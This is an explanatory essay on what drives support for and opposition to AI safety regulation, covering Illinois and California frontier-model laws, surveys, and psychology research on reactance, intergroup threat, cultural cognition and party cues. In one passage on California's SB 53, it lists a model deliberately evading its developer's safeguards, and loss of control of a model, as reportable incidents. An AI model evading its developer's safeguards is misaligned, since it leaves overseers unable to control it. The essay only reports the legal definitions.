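# How perceived threat and group identity shape the reception of AI safety regulation

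## AI safety rules, the groups they affect and the possible reasons for opposing them

AI safety regulation means binding rules that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These rules may require companies to test their models, report dangerous incidents, let outsiders audit their work or limit what they develop. Most apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and so to the few companies that can afford to build them. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier models, while Congress was still debating a federal one at the end of 2026.

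Having to comply with an AI safety rule does not reliably predict opposition to it. Some companies have backed rules that would bind them, while people sometimes oppose a rule that would never affect them. Opponents' reasons may include money, fear of losing power or standing, loyalty to a group, distrust of whoever would enforce the rule, or sincere disagreement about how dangerous AI is. People with different reasons could write the same letter to a legislator, so telling those reasons apart requires careful definitions.

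### What current rules require

Illinois has the clearest audit duty. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and yearly audits begin a year later. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act. The company then publishes a redacted copy of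 the report.

Much of the audit covers the company's own safety plan, which the act requires it to write and follow. Even so, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), earlier laws had companies describe how they manage risk, whereas Illinois wants them to demonstrate that those processes work.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Illinois allows 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for incidents that don't put lives in imminent danger.

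Neither law requires a model to reach a set mark on a test chosen by the state. The closest requirement is to assess risk and publish the outcome. In Illinois, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the day it deploys a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53 also lets the company choose its tests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard, and developers need only explain whether and how they assess such risks. People who object to "mandatory safety testing" may therefore be objecting to something quite different from people who object to SB 53.

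### Whose reactions matter

Frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the most at stake, and they have reasons both to oppose and to support regulation. Delays cost them money and can put them behind their rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race towards more general AI. But a rich company can absorb an audit bill that would hurt a smaller competitor. Critics who suspect companies of supporting rules for this reason call it regulatory capture, in which a firm or group shapes rules for its own benefit. A company's position can also change. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was essential, and that fifteen months later he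 was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision.

Most smaller firms fall below the thresholds, as do most open-model developers, who release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download and modify. However, Illinois counts computing power used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards its threshold, so on one reading its rules could cover a company that adapts a very large model released by someone else. Trade bodies often argue on behalf of small companies. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, for example, warned at a panel that inconsistent state requirements would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Investors have a separate stake, since a fund may own shares in both a frontier company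 and a dozen startups that depend on it.

Safety advocates want binding rules because they consider catastrophic harm a serious possibility. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors. Critics of present-day harms worry more about surveillance, discrimination, labour and corporate power. Some of them resent the attention given to catastrophe, which the AI Now Institute complains has often drawn policy away from harms that companies already cause. Both camps sometimes oppose a bill because they think it is too weak. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A count of a bill's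 opponents that ignores their reasons will therefore combine people who want stricter rules with people who want looser ones.

Politicians in the same party also disagree. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after a Republican White House sent a letter opposing it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, names four things that can turn a new issue partisan. Only one, the choice of policy tool, concerns what the rule itself does. The other three are how people define the problem, who speaks for it, and which existing policy field it falls into.

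The public mostly likes the idea of regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country, the average respondent agreed that AI requires regulation. But agreeing with that general statement takes little commitment, and it is weak evidence of how a voter would react to a particular bill after a familiar politician had attacked it.

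### Interest, threat, identity, trust and belief

Material interest is the money, work or freedom of action that a person or firm stands to gain or lose from a rule, now or in the future. Including future effects makes the term apply more broadly than it first appears to.

Psychologists distinguish a realistic threat, which endangers a group's resources, power or safety, from a symbolic threat, which endangers its values, standing or way of life. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI itself. Losing a job to a machine is a realistic threat, and seeing a machine do what people had thought uniquely human is a symbolic one. The distinction also applies to human opponents. An engineer may fear that a new agency will take away her power to release a model (realistic), or feel that the agency's supporters look down on people who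 build things for a living (symbolic).

Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, such as a political party, a profession or the open-source software community. It affects politics partly through party cues, which are signals that a person's party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. People can follow these cues without feeling threatened.

Trust here means the expectation that the people who make or enforce a rule will act competently and in good faith. It is separate from perceived risk, which is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Someone can rate the danger as very high and still expect a state agency to handle it badly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats perceived risk and trust as two influences on support for AI rules.

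### Threat from AI and threat from its regulators

The effect of perceived threat on support for AI safety rules depends on what people feel threatened by. Fear of AI gives people a reason to want rules, but those who fear regulators, or the advocates behind them, have a reason to resist rules even if they are also uneasy about AI. A survey that measured only how threatened people felt would combine these fears and might find no relation to their views on policy.

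There is fairly good evidence that fear of AI correlates with support for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among respondents who saw AI as a high risk, and those respondents also favoured safety over innovation more strongly when choosing between proposals. However, neither the study's design nor its sample size can show that the fear came first. People who already favour regulation may describe AI as risky for that reason.

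Experiments that try to make people fear AI have had less success in changing people's policy views. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI in general as more threatening, but had no effect on the policies they preferred. A short description may be too weak to change a political opinion. Or perceived threat may matter less than the surveys suggest, with fear of AI usually, but not always, raising support for rules.

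Fear of a rival group's AI is one important exception. Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett described four studies of it in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), an EASP conference programme. In the first, with 913 participants, people who felt more threatened by rival groups' AI were more likely to endorse deregulation at home. In the next two, messages about a rival's AI raised perceived threat but not explicit support for deregulation. In the last, with 595 participants, such messages did make people more willing to tolerate the repeal of existing rules. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a conference abstract without effect sizes, but the logic is easy to follow, as people who fear that a rival will develop AI first may see safety rules as a handicap.

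The claim that fear of regulators lowers support for AI safety rules rests largely on research on other kinds of regulation, including experiments on reactance, the urge to resist a rule because it feels like a loss of freedom.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Material interest | Opposition comes from those who bear the cost | Firms with a permanent exemption object as much as firms that pay |
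| Threat from the rule's backers | Opposition grows with the power the backers seem to seek | A credible limit on their power changes nothing |
| Social identity | Reactions change with the messenger while the rule stays fixed | People judge the text alike whoever proposes it |
| Distrust | Reactions change with the enforcer | People judge the rule alike whoever enforces it |
| Belief about risk | Reactions change with evidence of harm | An incident that people accept as real leaves them unmoved |

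Researchers have run versions of some of these tests on ordinary citizens. To test the role of material interest, Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people information about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. They expected this information to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose type of job it described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and as expected.

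Lundgren and Tallberg's survey came close to testing for distrust. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied in their aim, in whether government or the companies themselves held authority, and in whether the rules were national or international. Switching the aim from innovation to safety changed the probability of choosing a proposal by 12 percentage points. Switching from company to government authority changed it by about a quarter as much. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and for AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and company authority. The average citizen therefore cares somewhat about who enforces a rule, but much more about its purpose. It would be a mistake to assume the same of AI founders, who know the likely enforcers far better and have more to lose from them.

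The findings on group identity are mixed. Left-right ideology made no difference to support in the seven-country survey. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), using data on attitudes to European Union rules, similarly traces support mainly to whether people think current rules go far enough. But a study summarised in PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* found that party affiliation tends to predict people's positions. These findings may be compatible, because party is narrower than ideology and an average over seven countries can hide an ideological divide in one of them. None of the three studies isolates the effect of group identity, which would require comparing responses to the same rule from different messengers.

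Even a well-designed test can mislead, because more than one explanation can fit the same result. If a respected engineer endorses a bill and other engineers then support it, they may be following a member of their group, or they may reasonably assume that she has read the bill and knows what it would do. Responses to evidence of harm are similarly hard to interpret, since people can judge the evidence by their group's values (cultural cognition) or doubt it because they dislike the remedy (solution aversion).

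### A founder whom the rule exempts

Suppose a founder in Chicago runs a thirty-person company that adapts openly released models for hospitals. The company has revenue of $8 million and uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. The Illinois act doesn't require her to pay for an audit or file incident reports. She still signs an open letter against it and tells a reporter that it will crush small companies.

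She may have a financial reason to oppose the rules, so her opposition doesn't have to come from group loyalty. She may expect to grow enough for the rules to cover her. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Legislators may also lower the threshold. The text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. Or she may worry that audits will persuade a large developer to stop releasing the model weights her product depends on.

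Every other explanation fits her just as well. She may see the audit as a first step towards a licence that officials could refuse her (threat). Her friends may all have signed the letter, and her circle may make fun of the bill's supporters (identity). She may accept the aim but doubt that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which receives the incident reports, can make sense of them (distrust). She may think the catastrophe defined in the bill is very unlikely (belief about risk). Her remark about small companies doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it would be her most presentable argument under any of them.

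Changing one feature of the bill at a time would reveal more about the founder's reasons for opposing it. If a permanent exemption for companies of her size won her over, her reason could be interest, but it could also be a sense of threat, since the exemption would limit the state's power over her. If she came round when open-source engineers sponsored the identical text, identity would be the more likely reason. A different agency or a serious accident might also win her over. She might respond a little to each of these, since people can have more than one reason. A researcher couldn't know how a single founder would have reacted to the versions she never saw, so the study would need many founders, with the versions assigned among them at random.

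The motives for supporting a rule are no easier to infer than the motives for opposing it. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a brief aggregated report, states that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability and open-source work. The two companies may believe that the danger is real, but they may also support the bill because they can afford the audits.

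## What disputes over other regulation had shown by 2022

Long before any state regulated frontier models, psychologists and political scientists were running the kind of experiment that the Chicago founder's case calls for, changing one feature of a rule, or of a message about it, and keeping everything else the same. They asked about speed limits, carbon taxes, nanotechnology and air traffic control, and most of their participants were ordinary Americans with little at stake. The experiments gave each explanation some support, though the evidence for several is weaker than their popularity suggests.

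### Losing a freedom

Jack Brehm introduced the idea of reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He argued that when people believe they are free to do something and someone threatens or removes that freedom, they want it back. The desire is stronger when the freedom is more important or the threat is more serious. They may defy the rule or turn on whoever made it, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. A rule against something they never expected to do should provoke no reactance.

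Brehm and three colleagues used records to test whether people find an option more attractive when it is taken away. Students rated four records, and some expected to choose one to keep at a later session. The experimenters then told each student that the record they had ranked third hadn't arrived. Students who had expected a free choice tended to rate the missing record higher than before, while those who hadn't expected one did not.

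Researchers were able to look for the same effect in response to a real law when the Miami area banned phosphate detergents to reduce water pollution. In *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (1973), Mazis, Settle and Leslie compared housewives in Miami with housewives in Tampa, where shops still sold the detergents. The Miami women rated phosphate detergents as more effective than the Tampa women did. This fits Brehm's theory, but the women weren't randomly assigned to cities, and those in Miami may simply have noticed that the replacements washed less well.

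For decades researchers had no agreed way to measure reactance, so they had to infer it from results like these. Dillard and Shen proposed a measure in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005). They gave students messages about flossing and binge drinking, and concluded that reactance consists of anger mixed with critical thoughts about the message. This is hard to apply to a political dispute because people who simply disagree with a bill also get angry and think of arguments against it.

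Timing seems to matter too. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told participants that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some participants also read that the lower limits were definitely coming, and they liked the change more than people who read nothing about the government's plans. Others read that the limits might still fail to pass, and they liked the change less than that comparison group. If this holds more widely, opposition to a rule should be strongest while a legislature is still debating it and should partly fade once the rule is law. However, the experiments were small, and a lower speed limit is a minor burden on a driver. A company that can sue or lobby for repeal has less reason to accept a new law.

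### Threat from another group

Intergroup threat theory explains hostility between groups, whereas reactance doesn't require a rival group, since people can resent a rule without caring who wrote it. Walter and Cookie Stephan set out the first full version of the theory in *An Integrated Threat Theory of Prejudice* (2000), which traced hostility towards another group to four sources: realistic threats, symbolic threats, anxiety about dealing with the group's members, and negative stereotypes of them. Later versions kept only the realistic and symbolic threats, and distinguished threats to a person's group from threats to the person individually. In every version, perceiving a threat is enough to produce hostility, even if the other group is harmless.

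Walter Stephan and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants* (2005). Participants read descriptions of Rwandan immigrants as a realistic threat, a symbolic threat, both or neither. Attitudes were most negative when the description included both. Riek, Mania and Gaertner pooled 95 samples for *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes* (2006) and found that people who saw a group as more threatening, in whatever way, also tended to think worse of it. Much of that evidence is correlational, so in some cases dislike may have made the group seem threatening.

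These studies measured what people thought of a group, usually immigrants or an ethnic minority. Their findings apply to regulation only if an engineer sees a rule's supporters as a group separate from her own and her dislike of them lowers her opinion of the rule. Both are plausible, but research on prejudice doesn't establish either. It does suggest that supporters would provoke the most hostility if they seemed both to want control over engineers' work and to disapprove of it.

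### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

People can feel threatened by a proposed remedy even when they have no rival group in mind. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argued that people who deny a problem often dislike the proposed solutions rather than fear the problem itself, and that this dislike gives them a motive to doubt that the problem exists. A carbon tax is not evidence about the climate, so if mentioning a tax changes what people believe about the climate, something other than evidence is influencing them.

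Duke University's press release *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) gives the main result of the researchers' best-known experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology, 55% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, only 22% did. Democrats' beliefs were the same whichever policy they read about.

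To test whether this tendency was limited to Republicans or to climate change, the pair ran another study, on violent home break-ins. Some participants read a proposal to address them with looser gun control, and others read one for tighter control. Those with liberal views on guns were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So the tendency isn't limited to one party, and it seems to depend on whether the remedy conflicts with a person's values.

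The gap of 33 percentage points is probably an overestimate, because small studies that reach publication tend to exaggerate effects. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. Even the largest, divided by party and by remedy, would have averaged fewer than 50 people per group. According to Duke University, the researchers wanted larger samples and more specific methods.

The same result also has a less damning explanation. A Republican may have noticed that people who want carbon taxes tend to quote high estimates of warming. Learning that an estimate comes with a tax would then give him a weak reason to doubt the estimate. He would be judging the source, perhaps unfairly, without wanting the problem to be unreal. The experiment can't separate this suspicion from a motive to deny the problem.

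A proposed remedy can change how people judge the risk. An AI founder may call catastrophe very unlikely partly because they oppose licensing. An experiment could test this by describing the same danger to everyone and varying only the remedy.

### Reading the same facts through group values

Dan Kahan and his collaborators gave a broader account of why people disagree about risk, which they called cultural cognition. They measured people's values on two scales, one from hierarchy (respect for rank and established authority) to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism (putting the community's needs first). They expected individualists to dismiss a technology's dangers, because admitting them would justify restraints on markets. They expected egalitarians, who tend to blame industry for inequality, to find the same dangers easy to believe in.

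Nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, made a good test because few Americans had formed a view of it, and more than 80% had heard little or nothing about it. Polls had also found that the people who knew most about it liked it most, which raised hopes that information would win over everyone else. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested that hope with 1,862 adults in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as new medical treatments and stain-resistant clothing, and one on risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores favoring the benefits.

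| Group | Average with definition only | Average with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information left the overall average almost unchanged because it moved people in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians among people who read only the definition, but 0.24 points more favourable among those who read both paragraphs. Two short paragraphs thus divided the groups, though only modestly, and both groups stayed near the middle of the scale. The team used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the predicted direction. Even so, the separation between hierarchs and egalitarians as a whole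 was not significant at the usual 5% level.

The experiment also cast doubt on the idea that knowing about a technology makes people comfortable with it. Participants who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused. Individualists were more likely to have learned about it. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of the version published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, accuses commentators of confusing cause and effect. The same caution applies to experts. People who are already relaxed about AI may be more likely to become AI engineers, and people who are already worried may be more likely to study catastrophic risk.

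Later studies count against a well-known extension of the theory, the claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic gave 1,111 people a small table of figures to interpret. They told some that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the figures showed the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In the gun version, people with the best number skills divided most along political lines, as if they used their skill to reach the answer their side preferred. But Persson and colleagues didn't find this in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021). Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. These findings don't undermine the nanotechnology result,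 which never depended on the claim about skilled reasoners.

Another criticism does apply to the nanotechnology result. In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand pointed out that members of opposing groups usually differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties. When the groups respond differently to the same facts in an experiment, researchers can't tell which of the two was the cause. Druckman and McGrath made a similar argument about climate change in 2019. They observed that people who want an accurate answer but trust different sources can end up as divided as people defending their side.

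For example, suppose two readers both start out giving nanotechnology a 50% chance of doing more good than harm. The first trusts manufacturers and discounts environmental warnings. She thinks the paragraph on benefits is twice as likely to appear if the technology is good on balance, and she ignores the paragraph on risks. Her odds become two to one in favour, or about 67%. The second reader trusts environmental groups and discounts manufacturers, so he does the reverse and ends at about 33%. Each has updated correctly given whom they trust. Their groups may have taught them whom to trust, but neither reader reached a conclusion in order to protect a group.

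Separating these explanations requires changing how much a person's identity is at stake without changing the evidence or their prior beliefs. Cohen, Aronson and Steele came close in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000). They had some participants affirm a personal value unrelated to the topic, which should make a threat to any one belief easier to bear. Those participants became more open to evidence against their own position. Defending identity is therefore probably part of the explanation, though Kahan's nanotechnology data can't show how large a part. This matters to anyone trying to win support for a rule, because people with different prior beliefs might respond to a source they already trust, while people defending their identity might need reassurance before they will consider the evidence at all.

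### Following a party, and when people stop

Party cues are easier to study because a researcher can present the same policy with or without a politician's name attached. Donald Trump was especially useful because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so an experimenter could credibly attribute either to him. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope found that Republicans became more supportive of a policy when told that Trump favoured it, whether the policy was conservative or liberal. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives. Many of these conservatives may have used the label more to name their side than to describe their views on policy.

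The effect of a single party cue begins to fade within days. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, surveyed 773 American adults twice in January 2021. On each of five issues, including foreign aid and single-payer healthcare, participants saw either the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama or no cue. The cues moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale. About half of that effect remained three days later, though the plausible range was 10% to 84%.

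Tappin and Hewitt asked some participants for their opinions only in the second survey, so that they couldn't repeat earlier answers from memory. The cue's effect was no weaker among them. Alexander Coppock had earlier found that a smaller initial effect disappeared within ten days. The effects of newspaper opinion articles seem to last longer. In another experiment, about half of the initial effect remained after a month. A politician's endorsement may reach many people who would never read an argument, but it probably has to be repeated.

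People may follow party cues out of loyalty, because they feel that a good Democrat or Republican supports the party. Or they may use the party as a shortcut, assuming that its politicians want roughly what they want. Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, looked for a situation in which these explanations predict different reactions. If told that donors may have bought the party's position, people who follow out of loyalty should explain the suggestion away, while those who follow because they trust the party's motives should become less willing to follow.

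His first three experiments, run between November 2018 and April 2019, covered changes to state taxes and a plan to move air traffic control to a private non-profit body. Support for a proposal was about 8 percentage points higher among participants who learned that their party backed it than among those who got no party cue. The effect was about half as large among participants who also read a paragraph suggesting that lobbying or campaign donations lay behind the party's position.

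The identity of the lobbyists mattered little. In the third experiment, Democrats followed their party less even when the lobbyists were labour unions, which Democrats generally like. Among Republicans, suggesting that companies had influenced the party reduced the effect of the cue by 12 points, compared with 8 points for unions. Participants who read about the lobbying still expected nearly as good results from the policy as participants who saw only the cue. Robison concludes that people object to being used by self-interested politicians, even when they expect to like the result. This counts against the strongest version of the identity explanation, in which partisans defend their side whatever they learn about it.

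A fourth experiment, in September 2020, didn't repeat the result. The party cue raised support by 12 points alone and by 10 with the suggestion of lobbying, a difference too small to rule out chance. With all four experiments combined, the suggestion still cuts the cue's effect from 8 points to 4. Robison suggests that that year's presidential campaign had made people more eager to defend their own party. One null result can't confirm this explanation, but it is a reason for caution about how voters would react to AI companies' campaign spending, since most news of that spending reaches them close to an election.

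### Entrepreneurs who favour redistribution and oppose regulation

Almost everyone in these experiments was an ordinary citizen, and few had anything to gain or lose from the rules. Founders of technology companies do have such a stake, but before 2017 there was little systematic evidence of what they thought. Some commentators called Silicon Valley libertarian and others thought its entrepreneurs were loyal Democrats, but the political scientist Neil Malhotra recalled in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there had been no hard data.

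In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, whose companies had raised more than $19.6 billion in investment. For comparison, they also surveyed over 1,100 political campaign donors, as well as members of the general public, some of whom were wealthy.

The entrepreneurs mostly supported Democrats, and on economic redistribution they were typically at least as liberal as Democratic voters and donors. But their views on government regulation closely resembled those of Republican donors. Compared with other millionaires, they were more liberal on redistribution and more conservative on regulation.

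Self-interest can explain the founders' opposition to regulation but not their support for redistribution, which can also cost them money. The ease of endorsing higher taxes in a survey doesn't explain that support either, because the other millionaires could have endorsed them just as easily and were less inclined to.

Broockman and colleagues propose that people bring their values with them into an industry. Someone who admires markets and entrepreneurs is more likely to start a company, and that admiration also makes them suspicious of regulators. Working among like-minded people may then strengthen these views. To check whether founders held these values before they became wealthy, the team surveyed undergraduates at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Computer science students already held many of the founders' views, while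 biology students did not. The team also ran survey experiments, and traced the founders' opposition to regulation at least partly to their positive attitudes towards markets and entrepreneurship. Demographics, location and economic interest couldn't fully explain that opposition.

The student comparison suggests that values matter, but it doesn't rule out self-interest. A computer science student who plans to start a company has a future stake in light regulation. Biology students might have a similar stake in biotechnology, though, and they didn't show the same pattern. Broockman and colleagues argue that values explain some of the opposition to regulation that financial concerns don't.

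The Chicago founder may have written her letter because she had distrusted regulators since before she had a company, rather than because she was worried about future audit costs or felt pressure from friends. If so, exempting small firms would do little to win her over. But the survey's evidence on regulation is mostly about labour unions and labour-market rules, which limit how founders treat workers. A founder could oppose those rules and still accept a duty to test a product that might cause a catastrophe, especially if she believed that it might.

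## Attitudes to AI rules before sides had formed, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, few American politicians took a position on AI that their supporters could follow. The House and the Senate each had an AI caucus, but neither party had made AI rules its cause, and most voters had given them little thought. Surveys and votes from those years show how people reacted to AI rules with few party cues. Nearly everyone agreed that AI needed careful handling, but people were much more divided on whether the government should do it.

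### What the public thought in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. After reading a short definition of AI, 41% supported developing it, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. 82% agreed that AI or robots require careful management, and 6% disagreed, though agreeing with such a general statement took little commitment.

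About half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military to develop AI. For managing AI in the public interest, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies, but only 26% had it in the federal government. Some people who wanted AI managed may therefore have preferred to leave it to companies rather than the government.

Distrust didn't seem to turn people against AI itself, although people who distrust the industry or regulators behind genetically modified food and nanotechnology tend to see more risk in those technologies. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), a later analysis of the same survey, found that trust in the organisations handling AI did not predict support for developing it. That result concerns support for AI, not for AI rules, so distrust may still have affected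 what people thought of regulation.

The public considered catastrophe less important than AI problems already in the news. Each respondent rated five of 13 possible problems, and the average rating for every problem fell between "somewhat important" and "very important". Surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and data privacy, all much in the news that summer, were rated near the top. Respondents rated a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity as less important than AI that acts against its users' values and might physically hurt someone. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents rated the larger disaster lower because they thought it unlikely. Yet when asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person, 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

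Democrats were somewhat more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, even after controlling for income, education and other differences. But Jacobson and colleagues point out in their review of the survey that party made no significant difference to how important people thought it was to govern AI.

### Where opinions on AI rules came from

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tried to both measure and explain such opinions. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and fitted the answers to a structural equation model, a set of regression equations estimated together in which an outcome in one equation can be a cause in another.

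The team began with four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism (unease about new technology and the motives of those who make it). Four survey questions measured each value. Respondents then said how much they expected AI to benefit them and society, and whether AI should be used, carefully managed, and regulated by the government. In simplified form, the model is:

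- perceived benefit = a × values + b × background + error
- support = c × values + d × background + e × perceived benefit + error

Background includes age, income and politics. A value can affect support directly (c) or indirectly, by changing how much benefit people expect (a × e). If one extra point of techno-scepticism lowered perceived benefit by 0.3, and each point of perceived benefit raised support for use by 0.6, the indirect effect would be −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18.

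The software picks the coefficients that best reproduce the correlations in the survey. The team then fixed some paths at zero and refitted the model to find out which ones mattered. The table shows how much of the variation in each opinion the three versions explained.

| Opinion | Full model | No paths from values | No paths from perceived benefit to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% | 77% |
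| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% | 22% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% | 19% |

The 77% figure is probably an artefact. Perceived benefit and support for use are closely correlated, and in a model with no path between them, the software could account for that correlation only through people's values. That model also fitted the data worse.

Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but only weakly predicted views on managing and regulating it, so expecting to gain from AI did not make people much less willing to see it regulated. Values and background influenced opinions on rules mostly directly, rather than through perceived benefit. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more personal benefit from AI and were also more likely to want government regulation. Conservatives were more hesitant about using AI and expected less from it,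 but they were also less supportive of government regulation. Their views on regulation probably reflected their attitudes to government more than their attitudes to AI.

Values also didn't relate to attitudes as research on cultural cognition would predict, since both egalitarians and individualists tended to expect more personal benefit from AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, no cultural group was yet expected to dislike AI in 2021.

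The model can't be used to test whether fear of AI raised support for rules, because it contains no measure of how dangerous people thought AI was. General risk aversion is a poor substitute, and in this survey it was associated with more support for AI. Even the full model left 80% of the variation in views on regulation unexplained. The direction of the paths was also an assumption. It is reasonable to assume that opinions about AI hadn't changed people's basic values by 2021, but people may have credited AI with benefits because they already liked it.

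A separate survey covered 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom worked in technology. They were much more enthusiastic about AI than the public and slightly more supportive of managing it carefully, but their support for government regulation was almost identical. They rated recommendation systems as slightly less beneficial to society than the public did, so they didn't simply approve of whatever made the industry money. In 2021, a technical job evidently didn't commit people to opposing regulation. The survey is weak evidence about founders, though, because the students were mostly employees, and were more liberal and less individualistic than the average American.

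### One bill and four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues studied what politicians do when a bill reaches them, which surveys can't show. They examined the hearings, speeches and votes on five bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, and checked each bill for their four partisan triggers: problem definition, policy tool, stakeholders and policy area.

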